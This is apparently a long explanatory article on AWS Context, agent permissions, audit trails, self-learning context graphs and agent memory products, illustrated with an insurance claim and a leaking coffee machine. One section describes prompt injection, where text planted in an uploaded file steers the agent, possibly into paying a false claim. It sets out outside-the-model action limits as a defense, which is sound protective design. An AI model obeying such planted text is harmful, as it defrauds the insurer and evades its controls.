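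Disputed terms take longer to define. If a company had ten terms like net revenue, and each needed two one-hour meetings with four people, the meetings alone would take 80 hours of staff time. The people who know the rules may also be hard to replace. At BBVA, the rules for judging whether a loan applicant might default were spread across several systems, and Lagonsin reports that only a small group of specialists knew them.

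Shimmin advises companies to move money from manual data engineering to data stewardship, and cites a Futurum survey of 818 decision-makers in which nearly half were increasing their investment in semantic layers. Neither the survey result nor the accounts from BBVA and 3M include the hours stewards spent. A company could estimate this itself by defining its ten most disputed terms first and recording how long each one takes.

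## How an agent queries the graph and what it is allowed to see

The definitions and join paths in a context graph help an agent only if it finds the right ones while answering a question. Agents reach AWS Context through what AWS calls an agentic search API, or through MCP tools. According to AWS, the agent can run on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore (AWS's platform for hosting agents), in containers on Amazon EKS, or in any framework that supports MCP. Agents in Amazon Quick can also use the graph once a company turns the service on.

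### A water-damage claim from question to answer

AWS's own example is an insurance agent that assesses a water-damage claim and cites the exact policy clause behind its answer, Lagonsin reports. The details that follow are hypothetical. A pipe burst on 14 March 2026 in a house that had stood empty for 40 days. The owner renewed the policy on 1 April and reported the damage on 3 April. The insurer has these records:

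| Source | Record |
|---|---|
| `claims` table in Aurora | Claim 5512: `policy_no` 880, `claim_date` 3 April 2026, `inc_dt` 14 March 2026, `days_empty` 40, `cost` $6,200 |
| `policies` table in Redshift | Policy 880, April 2025 to March 2026: wording HO-24, deductible $500 |
| `policies` table in Redshift | Policy 880, April 2026 to March 2027: wording HO-26, deductible $1,000 |
| PDF in S3 | HO-24, clause 4.2: covers burst pipes in homes empty for up to 60 days |
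| PDF in S3 | HO-26, clause 4.2: covers burst pipes in homes empty for up to 30 days |

The column `claim_date` holds the day the customer reported the damage, and `inc_dt` holds the day it happened. A data steward has approved the join between the two tables and attached a rule: "Use the policy period and wording in force on `inc_dt`."

A claims handler asks the agent whether the policy covers claim 5512 and how much the insurer owes. The request could then proceed like this:

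1. The agent calls the search API or an MCP tool and asks for context on claims, coverage and water damage. The call includes the handler's identity.
2. AWS Context checks which sources and relationships the handler may use.
3. It searches for nodes close in meaning to the request, such as the `claims` table, and follows the permitted edges to `policies` and the wordings.
4. It returns the meanings of the two date columns, the steward's rule and the join path.
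5. The agent looks up claim 5512 in Aurora, then uses the policy number and `inc_dt` to find the right policy period in Redshift. That period ended on 31 March and has wording HO-24 and a $500 deductible.
6. The agent opens HO-24 and finds that clause 4.2 covers the damage, because the house had been empty for fewer than 60 days.
7. It answers that the insurer owes $5,700, and cites clause 4.2 of HO-24 and the two table rows.

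AWS's June post lists most of these parts but doesn't put them in order. Digital Today's *AWS launches knowledge graph services for AI agents*, citing VentureBeat, describes the third step as combining semantic search with reasoning over the graph. It adds that the service identifies how reliable each data source is.

The fifth step reads the insurer's own tables, so the agent gets the current cost of the claim even if the graph is a few days old. TechTarget's *AWS latest to introduce context layer for agentic AI* reports that Jake Dolezal criticized AWS's announcements in June for concentrating on data lakes, warehouses and static files when agents increasingly need live operational data. The released service partly addresses this criticism by supporting operational databases such as Aurora and DynamoDB.

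The June post does not specify whether the agent writes the queries in the fifth step or AWS Context runs them, which affects how far a company can rely on its rules. In the Stardog product that HKU SPACE AI Hub describes, the agent sends one query in business terms. The semantic layer rewrites it as SQL for each database, joins the results and applies the rules itself. If the agent writes the SQL, it can receive the steward's rule and still leave out the date condition. An insurer could test this by giving an agent 50 claims from customers who had recently renewed their policies and checking which policy period it used for each.

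### The same claim without the graph

With RAG alone, the agent would search the policy wordings for passages about burst pipes and empty homes. The two versions of clause 4.2 are almost identical, so the search could easily rank HO-26 first. The agent would then reject the claim, because 40 days is more than 30, and cite a real clause from the wrong year's policy.

The other older method gives a model the table and column names and lets it write the SQL. The model can join the two tables on `policy_no`, but policy 880 has two rows, so it also has to choose a date column to pick between them. If it uses `claim_date`, which has the clearer name, it gets the new policy period and calculates $6,200 − $1,000 = $5,200. If it uses no date, it gets both rows, and any total of the insurer's claims would count this one twice. The agent also hasn't checked whether the policy covers the damage, because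 neither table contains the clause.

| Route | What the agent relies on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAG | Clause 4.2 of HO-26 | Claim rejected, $0 |
| SQL from the bare schema | Policy period that began in April 2026 | $5,200 |
| Context graph | Steward's rule, earlier policy period, clause 4.2 of HO-24 | $5,700 |

The graph prevents both errors because it connects the date of the damage to a policy period and that period to a document. If the steward had approved the join without the date rule, the agent with the graph could have made the same mistake as the agent without it.

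Shimmin adds that agents with basic RAG invent join paths, and that a model guessing at SQL can write queries slow enough to crash a production server. He argues that MCP lets an agent browse approved business entities before it writes anything. That should reduce bad joins, but an agent using the right join can still request ten years of claims when it needs only one year.

Shimmin also writes that basic RAG "breaks down every time" when agents use it for complex business operations. This criticism fits the 59.4% of companies' RAG systems in Futurum's survey that used only basic or hybrid search, but it is too strong for RAG as a whole in 2026. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base is now generally available* (2026), for example, describes a newer system that plans a series of searches, evaluates interim answers and re-ranks the results. Such a system might first look for the wording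 that applied in March and then search only that document, if the files are dated.

A capable model might also get the SQL right without the steward's rule, by sampling some rows, seeing that `inc_dt` is never later than `claim_date`, and recalling that home insurance usually depends on when the damage happened. But it would have to work this out again for every question, and it might choose differently next time. The steward makes the choice once, in a rule that applies to all the insurer's agents. The graph route still needs document retrieval to find the clause, and HKU SPACE AI Hub's page recommends using a semantic layer and RAG together.

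### Whose permissions apply

AWS designed each call to AWS Context to inherit the permissions of the user who makes the request, so an agent working for a claims handler can read only what the handler can read. Two AWS services set these permissions. Identity and Access Management (IAM) determines which people and programs may use which AWS resources. Lake Formation sets permissions on tables in a data lake, and AWS says these can apply to individual rows, columns and cells. Donald Farmer of the consultancy TreeHive Strategy told TechTarget that inheriting the user's permissions was the best idea in the June announcement.

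The restriction also covers the graph's edges, so an agent can follow only the relationships that its user may see. This is useful because metadata can be sensitive too. For example, an edge from `employees` to a table called `planned_layoffs` would reveal that layoffs are planned, even to someone who couldn't open either table.

Stardog's product has a comparable control. In HKU SPACE AI Hub's example, an HR user and a marketing user run the same query for customers' Social Security numbers. The HR user gets them, but for the marketing user, the software treats that part of the graph as if it didn't exist and never requests the column from the database.

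However, hiding part of a graph can bring back the retailer's revenue error. If a sales manager has no access to the finance table, and the service hides everything connected to it, the agent will find only one definition of net revenue. With no reason to ask which definition the manager means, it will report $92 million for the board. The retailer could avoid this by letting every employee read the definitions while restricting the figures. The retailer should first check that AWS Context allows different permissions for a definition and the data it describes.

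### How the user's identity reaches the data

An agent is a separate program from the user's browser or office software, so each service it calls needs a way to identify the user the agent represents. The June post doesn't name the mechanism that AWS Context uses, but AWS offers several for agents and applications in general.

In one of them, an application takes on an IAM role, which is a set of permissions that a program can use temporarily, and attaches the user's identity to the session. AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* explains that services can use this identity both to decide on access and to log who made the request. When AWS (2024) simplified the process, it distinguished services that can authorize access by user from those that only log the user's name. If a service only logs the name, the agent can read whatever the role's permissions allow, which may be much more than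 the user is allowed to read.

AgentCore has supported a newer mechanism, on-behalf-of token exchange, since April 2026. A token is a digital pass that a program presents with each request. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026), the agent's developer can trade a user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent and works for one particular resource. The user doesn't have to approve each exchange.

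One agent may need several of these methods. AWS's security blog describes a design in which the agent reads DynamoDB with credentials limited to the user and queries Salesforce with a token for the same user. But it searches internal documents under its own IAM role and filters the results by their metadata. If someone mislabels a confidential file, the filter can let it through, because the role has access to it. Bedrock can also limit search results to documents the user may read, based on a user identifier field documented in AWS's *UserContext*. The application has to send the right identifier, so a bug that mixed up two users' sessions could expose one user's documents to the other.

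### What the audit record shows

An auditor who reviews claim 5512 needs a source trace and an access log, which records who read what. AWS's *Using trusted identity propagation with Amazon managed applications* explains that CloudTrail, AWS's record of activity in an account, and the logs of individual services include the user's identity and the actions an application took on that user's behalf. For this claim, the logs might show that the claims agent, acting for a named handler, read the two tables and HO-24 at 10:42 on a certain day.

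The source trace links the answer to the data behind it, in this case clause 4.2 and the two table rows. The auditor can open the clause and compare it with the decision, which is much faster than reconstructing the agent's work from a log. Bobby George told Lagonsin that in 3M's trial the agents' answers all traced back to a "certified source."

An answer can cite a real clause and still be wrong, as the RAG agent's was. The auditor would notice the error only by checking which wording applied in March. If the insurer rewrites its date rule next year, an auditor will also need the old text to understand this year's decisions. The graph's metadata is available in Iceberg tables, so the insurer could save a dated copy whenever a steward changes a rule.

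The access log is useful only if the user's identity reaches every service in the chain. Teleport, which sells access-control software, warns that when developers build on AgentCore without passing the identity along, CloudTrail records a generic name such as "agentcore-bot." A developer can check for this problem by sending one request as a test user and looking for that user's name in the log.

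The check should include the longest chain of agents the company runs. NHIMG, an industry group that works on identities for software, says systems often lose the user's identity when one service hands work to another, especially when many agents work across several AWS accounts. It adds that no universal standard for preventing this exists yet.

### When the user's permissions don't fit the task

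To settle claim 5512, the agent needs one claim, one policy and one wording. But it inherits all of the handler's access, which may cover 60,000 claims, including the medical notes in injury cases. At five minutes per claim, a person would need more than two years of full-time work to read them all. An agent could search them in minutes, so permissions that caused little trouble when only people used them can become a serious risk.

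Token exchange narrows this access, but a token for the whole claims database would still let the agent read the other 59,999 claims. The insurer could instead give the agent a tool that accepts a claim number and returns only that claim and its policy. The agent would then be less able to answer questions the designers hadn't expected, such as whether other houses on the street had burst pipes that week.

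An agent that reviews new claims overnight has no user's permissions to inherit, because no handler is logged in. AWS recommends creating a dedicated IAM role for each type of agent, with a name that distinguishes it from roles for people. The insurer then has to choose the role's permissions. If the role gives access to every kind of claim and the agent posts its summary where the whole department can read it, staff may see medical details that they couldn't have queried themselves. Separate agents for home and injury claims, each with its own role and readers, would reduce that risk.

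Scheduled agents also need an owner. Teleport points out that an employee's access through an agent can remain after the employee leaves, so the insurer should review its agents' roles whenever it removes a departing employee's account.

### Misleading documents and limits on actions

Permissions control who can open a document, but they don't verify its contents. A contractor's report attached to claim 5512 might exaggerate the damage, by mistake or on purpose. Someone could also plant text in a file to influence the model that reads it, an attack known as prompt injection. The identity check still lets the agent read the report because the handler is entitled to read it.

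A handler who looks at the source trace and sees that a coverage decision rests on a customer's upload instead of the policy wording has a good reason to check the decision. The insurer can also tell its agents to take coverage rules only from the wordings and to treat uploads as evidence about the damage. But models don't always keep rules and evidence separate, so the insurer also needs to limit what an agent can do after it reads a document.

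These limits have to be separate from read access. A handler may be allowed to approve payments as well as read claims, and an agent that inherited both rights could pay a claim based on a false report. AWS addresses this mainly through AgentCore. At re:Invent 2025 it added policy controls that let administrators define the tools and actions an agent may use, and C# Corner's *AWS Unveils Major Cloud and AI Innovations at re:Invent 2025* reports that the system enforces them before any tool call runs. Greenlight has a similar role. Because these checks run outside the model, text that misleads the model doesn't change them.

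The insurer could let the agent pay claims of up to $1,000 and require a handler's approval for anything larger. The agent could then prepare the $5,700 payment for claim 5512, but couldn't send it until a handler approved it. The same would apply if a false report led the agent to request $50,000. The agent could still pay an inflated $900 claim without approval. It could also wrongly reject a claim, since a rejection involves no payment. The insurer would therefore also need people to review a sample of small payments and rejections.

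## Learning from agents' use, and how errors spread

The insurer's steward had to notice that the two date columns mattered and write a rule about them. AWS says AWS Context can also learn from the agents' own work, by tracking which sources produce correct results, which join paths agents rely on and which of the stewards' rules they apply. It ranks sources by how much agents use them. When one agent finds a correct join path or works out what an ambiguous column means, the service passes the discovery to the company's other agents.

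This could save a lot of repeated work. Suppose an agent needs six queries to work out that `inc_dt` is the date of the damage. Twenty agents working separately would run 120 queries, but if they shared the first agent's finding, six would be enough. In his New York keynote, Sivasubramanian said the graph "improves itself over time," and *AWS enters the context layer race* presents this learning as the feature that sets AWS's design apart in a crowded market.

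Donald Farmer liked the idea of a graph that learns from agents' use, but told TechTarget that it "assumes the agents are getting things right." Agents can follow wrong join paths and use the wrong sources, he said, and the graph would then spread those errors without human involvement, possibly without anyone noticing. He wanted to know which feedback signals would correct for this. A mistake in AWS Context could reach every agent in the company, whereas one in Quick's personal graph affects one user.

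### How a small lead grows

Suppose the insurer has no date rule yet, and its agents have handled 100 claims in which the customer renewed the policy between the damage and the report. The answer in each case depends on which date column the agent uses. The agents matched 60 claims to a policy by `claim_date`, which is wrong, and 40 by `inc_dt`, which is right. A service that ranks paths by use would put the `claim_date` path first.

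Suppose agents have used a wrong path 60 times and the right one 40 times, so the wrong path ranks first. If 90 of every 100 new queries follow the top-ranked path and 10 follow the other, the wrong path's share of uses rises from 60% to 75% (150 of 200) after 100 queries and to 80% after 200, and it keeps climbing toward 90%. The extra uses are not evidence that the path is right, because the agents chose it for its rank.

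The same process reduces errors when most early queries are correct. If 60 of the first 100 queries had used `inc_dt`, wrong answers would fall from 40 in the first 100 to 10 in the next 100. Ranking by use reinforces whatever agents already tend to do, so it works best on questions they usually get right.

Enough corrections can reverse the order. Suppose each correction moves one use from the wrong path's tally to the right path's. If claims handlers correct six of the 60 wrong answers, the tally becomes 54 to 46 and the wrong path stays first. With 11 corrections, it becomes 49 to 51 and the right path moves ahead. If the insurer waits until the tally is 150 to 50, it needs 51 corrections.

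Suppose instead that a reviewer checks ten answers from each path and the service ranks the paths by how many were correct. `inc_dt` then ranks first, with ten correct answers to none for `claim_date`, no matter how often agents have used each path.

| Ranking method | Path ranked first | Wrong answers in the next 100 | Wrong path's share of all 200 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking, agents choose as before | – | 60 | 60% |
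| Number of uses | `claim_date` | 90 | 75% |
| Uses, after 6 corrections | `claim_date` | 90 | 75% |
| Uses, after 15 corrections | `inc_dt` | 10 | 35% |
| Checked results | `inc_dt` | 10 | 35% |

AWS's June post gives no formula, so the real ranking may give more weight to correct results than these examples do.

### A wrong path that usually works

If customers report damage 18 days after it happens, and claims are spread evenly over the year, the policy renews between the damage and the report in about 5% of claims (18 ÷ 365). In the other 95%, both date columns give the same policy period.

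This makes the error much harder to correct. Suppose agents handle 1,000 claims of all kinds, use `claim_date` for 600 of them, and get only about 30 of those 600 wrong. Even if handlers caught all 30, the tally would move only to 570 against 430, and the wrong path would still rank first. Random checks could miss the problem too, since ten randomly chosen answers from the `claim_date` path have about a 60% chance of all being right.

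The insurer could instead run both paths on the same 1,000 claims and review only the 50 or so where the two give different policy periods. A steward who opened five of those would probably see which column was wrong. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, draws a similar lesson from earlier research. A stored experience that worked before may not suit the current task, and agents may need to verify it before using it.

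### What counts as a correct result

AWS has not disclosed how the service decides that a result was correct, and the possible tests would give very different rankings. The service might count any query that runs without an error as a success, but the `claim_date` query would pass that test. It might treat an answer as correct if the user accepts it, but a handler who doesn't know the date rule would accept the wrong deductible. Comparing the answer with the final settlement would be more reliable, but the settlement may come weeks later and may itself be based on the agent's answer.

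AWS gives more detail about a separate memory feature for agents on AgentCore. *Build agents to learn from experiences using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore episodic memory* describes how the feature assesses whether each conversation achieved its purpose and gives a justification based on specific moments in it, so developers can see what counts as success. The method could still miss the insurer's error, because a conversation in which the handler thanks the agent for the wrong figure looks successful. AWS doesn't say whether AWS Context uses anything similar.

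Agreement among agents is also weak evidence. *KEEPER* (2026), a paper on how agents rewrite their memory during long tasks, cites earlier work that found consistent errors across independent samples from language models. If the insurer's agents all run on one model, they may all prefer `claim_date` because its name is clearer. The 60 uses would be closer to one repeated mistake than to 60 separate judgments.

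### Experiments with stored experience

The closest experimental evidence comes from agents that store and reuse records of past tasks. Such a record differs from an edge in a context graph, but both carry the result of one task into later ones.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested three agents. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one planned routes for a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on a network. Each started with 100 to 180 stored examples. The researchers then varied which completed tasks the agent added to its memory, and measured how often it succeeded:

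| What the agent added | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than learning nothing, though only slightly so for network attacks, because when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output too, including its mistakes. To isolate this effect, the researchers gave the driving agent the same examples with correct routes in place of its own. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent stored every task or relied on the model's approval, but narrowed with the strict check.

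The same researchers' test of two ways to delete records bears most directly on ranking by use. Deleting records that the health agent seldom retrieved cut its memory from 1,012 records to 302 but left accuracy at about 39%. Deleting records that had led to poor results raised accuracy to 42.7%, even though the agent kept 784 of them. Low use was a good sign that the agent could do without a record, but poor results were better for identifying harmful records.

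That second method needs a good judge. When the language model was the judge, deletion by results lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the model sometimes removed useful records. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, which is far weaker than the models companies can use in late 2026. A current model would probably judge better, so the losses may be smaller.

### Why deleting the error may not be enough

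An agent can relearn a wrong rule after it has been deleted. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this "error reproduction" in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. The agent's memory keeps a record of what the agent did while following the rule. When the agent later draws lessons from that record, it writes the same rule again. If the insurer removed the `claim_date` path but let the service infer new paths from old queries, the service could infer the same path again.

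Wang and colleagues tested agents over ten rounds of household tasks, online shopping and science exercises, all in text-based simulations. In one comparison, agents wrote guidance for each task and either stored it for later or threw it away. Throwing it away worked better in all four settings. With the Llama-4-Scout model, success on household tasks was 54.7% without stored guidance and 26.7% with it. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the rates were 96.0% without it and 92.7% with it.

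A company's rules can still help an agent if they are correct. In a separate test on 30 tasks, Wang and colleagues gave an agent rules prepared in advance. It succeeded on 40% with correct rules, 23% with none and 20% with wrong ones. In the main experiment, the harmful rules were ones that agents had inferred themselves. Having GPT-5.5 review new rules before storage raised success on the shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved rules to the agent that normally discarded its guidance lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

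The evidence that faulty rules produce more faulty rules is weaker. Rules that agents wrote after working with a suspect rule were more often suspect themselves, by up to 55 percentage points in one setting. Wang and colleagues treat this as an association, since they did not control for factors such as task difficulty.

*MemDoctor* (2026) inserted false values into an agent's memory of conversations that included images, then followed individual errors from memory to answer. By the end of the experiment, 80% of the false values were still there, and they had raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points. The agent cited the false record in 97% of its wrong answers, so a source trace can lead to a record that is itself wrong. The failure rate rose by 68 points when the false record was the only evidence, but by 10 when other records or images still supported the right answer. This is a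 good reason to let agents that use a context graph check the original policy or table as well as the learned path.

Errors can also spread through the people who read the answers. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) separates the effect of an error that stays in memory from the effect of the way it changes users' later questions. A handler who hears that a claim falls under the new policy may next ask about that policy's exclusions, which makes the agent more likely to stay with the wrong year. The relative size of the two effects varied by type of information and by model. Errors about users' preferences lasted longest with a small Qwen model, while errors about plans lasted longest with a small OLMo model.

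### Ways to answer Farmer's objection

Steward approval is the strongest safeguard if it comes before sharing. AWS says other agents pick up a discovery without anyone having to re-curate the graph, but doesn't explain how this fits with the stewards' review. If discoveries wait for approval, an error spreads only if a steward misses it, but useful discoveries are delayed too.

A company can find out which applies before it relies on the feature. It could set up two small test tables, have one agent use a deliberately wrong join many times, and then ask a second agent a question that needs the same tables. If the second agent uses the wrong join before a steward has approved it, the company knows that errors can spread before review. Stewards also need to see more than usage counts, because a path with 150 uses looks trustworthy. The review should include cases where that path and the alternative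 give different results.

User corrections are a second safeguard, and BBVA's pilot suggests they can help. Gregorio Blanco told Lagonsin that the bank's agent "learns from every correction," and credited corrections with part of its gain in accuracy. He didn't say who made them or whether anyone reviewed them first. Corrections from the few specialists who know a bank's rules would be valuable, but a correction from someone who misunderstands a rule could mislead every other agent.

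For the insurer, the reason for a correction is more useful than the correction. Changing a deductible to $500 fixes one claim, but a reason such as "Use the policy in force when the damage happened" fixes all 30 wrong answers and similar ones that nobody noticed. The insurer could ask handlers for a reason and send it to the steward, who would turn it into a rule if it was right.

BBVA's agent also asks when something is undefined, which can stop an error before the first use, but only if the agent recognizes the gap. An agent that sees two date columns and no guidance has a reason to ask which one applies. Once the service ranks `claim_date` first, the choice looks settled, and the agent may stop asking. To prevent this, the insurer could tell its agents to treat a path as settled only after a steward has approved it, and to ask about any other path when the alternatives give different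 answers.

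## Agent memory and how it differs from shared business context

The insurer's date rule applies to every claim, so all the insurer's agents need it. But much of what an agent learns concerns only one customer or task. Agent memory keeps information from an agent's earlier sessions for use in later ones. An agent may therefore need the current conversation, its memory of earlier sessions, and the business context shared across the organization.

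### One leaking coffee machine

Suppose the retailer also sells coffee machines. Lina, who runs the breakfast room at Harbor Hotels, contacts the retailer's support agent on 12 May because her machine is leaking and its warning light is red. She reported the same leak on 5 May and fitted a new seal on the agent's advice, but it didn't help. On 8 May a technician replaced the pump and recorded the visit in the retailer's `repairs` table. Lina has said she would rather have a new machine than another repair.

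The retailer's policy is to replace a machine after two failed repairs, including repairs that customers make on the agent's advice, so Lina is due a new one. To work this out, the agent needs the current conversation (the leak is back), its memory (the seal failed) and the business context (the policy, and where to find records of technicians' visits). Without the memory, it would find only the pump repair, count one failure and book another technician.

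| Fact | Where it belongs | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The warning light is red | Current conversation | Memory keeps it, and in August the agent assumes the light is still on |
| The new seal didn't stop the leak | Memory | The agent forgets it and recommends another seal |
| Lina prefers a new machine to a repair | Memory | It enters the shared context, and the agent offers every customer a new machine |
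| The retailer replaces a machine after two failed repairs | Business context | Memory keeps a copy, and the agent follows it after the policy changes |

Treating Lina's preference as policy could cost the retailer an extra $30,500 a month if a repair costs $90, a new machine costs $700, and 50 customers a month report leaks that a repair would fix.

A policy stored in memory is harder to notice. If the retailer starts replacing machines after one failed repair, new customers will benefit immediately, but the agent may still apply the old rule to Lina because her memory record contains it.

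*How Agentic Memory Enables Durable, Reliable AI Agents*, by Bhonsle, Abraham and Govindarajan, describes how Salesforce tries to prevent such mistakes. It warns that mixing the current session with long-term memory can make private or one-time information persist. The design also gives trusted company records priority over remarks in conversations, so the current policy should outrank an old version that Lina once quoted.

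### From a message to a memory

AWS's own product for this is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory. AWS's *How it works* describes the process, which would handle Lina's case like this:

1. **Save.** The application saves each message as an event, with the time and the identifiers of the user and session. Nobody can edit an event afterwards. The agent can reload these events, which form its short-term memory.
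2. **Extract.** A model reads the events in the background and writes short records, such as "Lina fitted a new seal on 5 May, but the machine still leaks."
3. **Consolidate.** The model compares each new record with existing ones, then adds it, merges it into an older record or skips it.
4. **Retrieve.** When Lina returns, the agent searches for records close in meaning to her request, or lists the records stored for her.
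5. **Correct.** The application can update or delete a record.

The service can extract facts, user preferences, session summaries and episodes, which are records of how the agent handled a task and how the task turned out. Developers choose which of these it extracts. If they choose none, the service creates no long-term memories.

AWS publishes the model's default instructions, so developers can see what it is likely to keep. Under these instructions, the model should extract facts only from the user's messages and use the agent's replies as background. The agent's statements about policy are therefore less likely to end up in the memory stored for Lina. If Lina misquotes the policy, though, the model could still store her version.

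The instructions also call for "personal" facts about the user, so a model following them might keep Lina's job title and omit the seal's part number, which matters more to a technician. Developers can change the instructions or replace the whole extraction process with their own.

Contradictions need particular care. Suppose Lina asks in May for parts to go to the hotel on Pier Street, then in June asks for them to go to Hill Road. Under the default instructions for facts, the model should add the second address as a new record and leave the first unchanged. This preserves the history, but a search for her delivery address could return both, so the agent has to check the dates. For preferences, the model is allowed to modify the existing record.

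AWS says consolidation can delete records that newer ones supersede, so an old address may disappear. Developers can test this by storing two contradictory addresses and then listing the records.

Extraction takes time, so if Lina returns a minute after a conversation, the agent may have to reload the original messages. Episodes take even longer if a conversation seems unfinished, because the service waits in case the user continues it.

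Deleting a record in AgentCore Memory doesn't delete the message it came from, because the service stores the two separately. A company that has to erase a customer's data should therefore delete both. The service can also send a notice whenever a record changes, but a deletion notice contains only identifiers. If auditors may need the deleted text, the company has to save a copy before the record is deleted.

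### Who can see a memory

AgentCore Memory files each long-term record under a namespace, which works like a folder path. A path can cover one session, one user or all users whose conversations the service processes the same way. AWS's *Memory organization in AgentCore Memory* shows how administrators can use IAM policies to limit which paths an agent may read.

Small mistakes in a path can expose data. A search for `/actors/104` would also match `/actors/1042`, which is Harbor Hotels, so AWS recommends ending each path with a slash.

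The retailer also has to decide whether to file memories by person or by organization. If it files everything under Lina, a colleague who calls about the same machine will have to explain the failed seal again, but filing everything under Harbor Hotels may lead the agent to treat Lina's preferences as her colleague's. Since August 2026, developers have been able to add up to five custom variables to namespace paths, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports flexible namespace variables* (2026). The retailer could therefore file repair history by organization and preferences by person.

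Agents in different AWS accounts can also share a memory, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports cross-account access* (2026) announced in June. That would help if the retailer's support and repair departments had separate accounts.

The episode feature adds another risk because it can draw general lessons ("reflections") from many users' episodes. AWS warns developers to consider privacy when reflections combine users' episodes, and suggests limiting them to one user if privacy is a concern. Reflections across users could also turn a few customers' preferences into advice for everyone.

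### Memory products outside AWS

Salesforce's version is part of Data 360, its customer data platform. Salesforce's *Agentic Memory* describes three kinds of stored information: conversation summaries, facts about a person, and preferences. Each preference has a confidence score from 0 to 1, and one that the system only infers can't score above 0.75. If Lina only asked what a new machine cost, a preference inferred from her question could score at most 0.75, while one she stated directly could score higher.

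Preferences lose relevance over time unless new conversations reinforce them, but facts persist indefinitely. So the agent might still treat Lina as the breakfast manager long after she changes jobs.

Salesforce is less clear about which agents can read these memories. It says that any agent dealing with a person can use the facts and preferences stored about that person in the same data space, but also that each agent reads only its own data. The second statement may refer to conversation summaries, which each agent produces separately. A company could test this by telling one agent a harmless fact and asking another about it.

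Meko, from the database company Yugabyte, keeps an agent's memories private at first. Yugabyte's *Get Started with Meko* explains that users can promote a memory to "Collective Memory," where other agents can find it. They can also upload documents for every agent with access to the project. Pescador, in *Your Meko Questions, Answered*, reports Yugabyte's claim that the product's architecture keeps a poisoned (false or malicious) memory from spreading. The claim is plausible while the memory stays private. Once someone promotes it, other agents can use it, so the protection depends on who may promote memories and how carefully they check them.

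Mem0 sells a memory component that developers manage from their own code. Its functions include search, updates, and soft and hard deletes. A soft delete usually hides a record but keeps it recoverable, while a hard delete removes it. Since the application makes the requests, its developers have to make sure each search covers only the right user's memories.

Companies that supply AI models and assistants offer memory too. AI Engineer's *Agent memory* describes an early version of ChatGPT that saved a dietary preference from one conversation and used it in later ones. The user could view and delete the saved preference. Microsoft offers memory in Foundry, its platform for building agents, and keeps each user's memory separate.

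| Product | What it stores | Who can see it | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore Memory | Messages, facts, preferences, summaries, episodes | Depends on namespaces and IAM policies | Update or delete records |
| Mem0 | Memories from earlier sessions | Depends largely on the application | Update, soft delete or hard delete |
| Salesforce Agentic Memory | Conversation summaries, facts, preferences | Agents that deal with the person, within Salesforce's access rules | Delete records; preferences also fade |
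| Meko | Conversations, memories, documents, records of decisions | One agent, until someone promotes the memory | Trace a bad fact to whoever introduced it |
| ChatGPT (early version) | Details from a user's conversations | That user | The user deletes the item |
| Microsoft Foundry | Preferences and conversation history | Separated by user | Update or delete items |

A user who can see a memory, as in ChatGPT, can correct it without help. Business products leave corrections mostly to developers and administrators, who may not know that Lina's address is out of date. The retailer could show customers what its agent remembers about them and let them change it.

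### Where memory and context graphs overlap

Vendors don't always separate memory from business context. *What is a context graph?*, Htet's article for the graph database company Neo4j, uses the term for a memory system that links company knowledge, conversation history and the agent's past reasoning. Salesforce calls Data 360 "the memory" when describing how the platform combines business context with operational data. Buyers should ask what a product stores and who approves that content, since the name may not make this clear.

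The biggest practical difference is review. Neo4j's *When your agents share a brain* describes a design in which whatever one agent learns from a customer is immediately available to all the others. Lina wouldn't have to explain the failed seal to the billing agent, but a false statement would spread just as quickly. AWS Context at least gives stewards a place to catch such errors.

The two kinds of product overlap most in storing information that several agents share. AWS suggests letting agents share namespaces in AgentCore Memory so that they don't each keep a copy of reference material. A company with three agents and a short list of policies could store the policies there and do without a context graph. But it would have to arrange its own review of changes, and the policies wouldn't be linked to tables such as `repairs`.

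In Lina's case, the agent would do better with both, because it could look up the failed seal in AgentCore Memory and get the policy and the join path to `repairs` from AWS Context. Salesforce's *Agentic Context* describes combining some of this work in one request, which applies access rules and then returns memories, conversation history and profile data.

Some memories should eventually become business context. If 40 customers report that the new seal didn't stop a leak, the retailer probably has a faulty part. In its account of Meko, the analyst firm theCUBE Research distinguishes memory, which reflects interactions, from knowledge, which the organization has validated. An engineer could test the seal, and a steward could then add a rule that agents should stop recommending it. The 40 customers' names and preferences should stay in memory.

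### What memory benchmarks test

Most benchmarks for agent memory test whether a system can answer questions about earlier conversations. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) summarizes several of them and introduces another, MERIT, which tests what an agent does with its memory:

| Benchmark | What the agent or memory system has to do |
|---|---|
| LoCoMo (2024) | Answer questions about very long conversations spread over many sessions |
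| LongMemEval (2025) | Answer from about 115,000 tokens (word fragments) of history, including facts that change and questions it should decline |
| BEAM (2025) | Answer questions about conversations of up to 10 million tokens |
| HaluMem (2025) | Extract, update and use memories without inventing anything |
| MERIT (2026) | Complete a task, with success judged by the final state of a simulated world |

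MERIT's hardest tasks test whether an agent acts on the latest value, which is closer to support work than a question-and-answer test is. An agent that answers "Hill Road" when someone asks for Lina's delivery address would pass a question-and-answer test, but it might still send the next part to Pier Street.

*From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) also focuses on outdated information. Its benchmark, Memora, requires answers that combine information from several sessions and avoid memories that have since been invalidated. It compares six memory systems, including Mem0, using GPT-4o-mini to write all the answers. This makes the comparison fairer, but a stronger model may be better at identifying the newer of two addresses.

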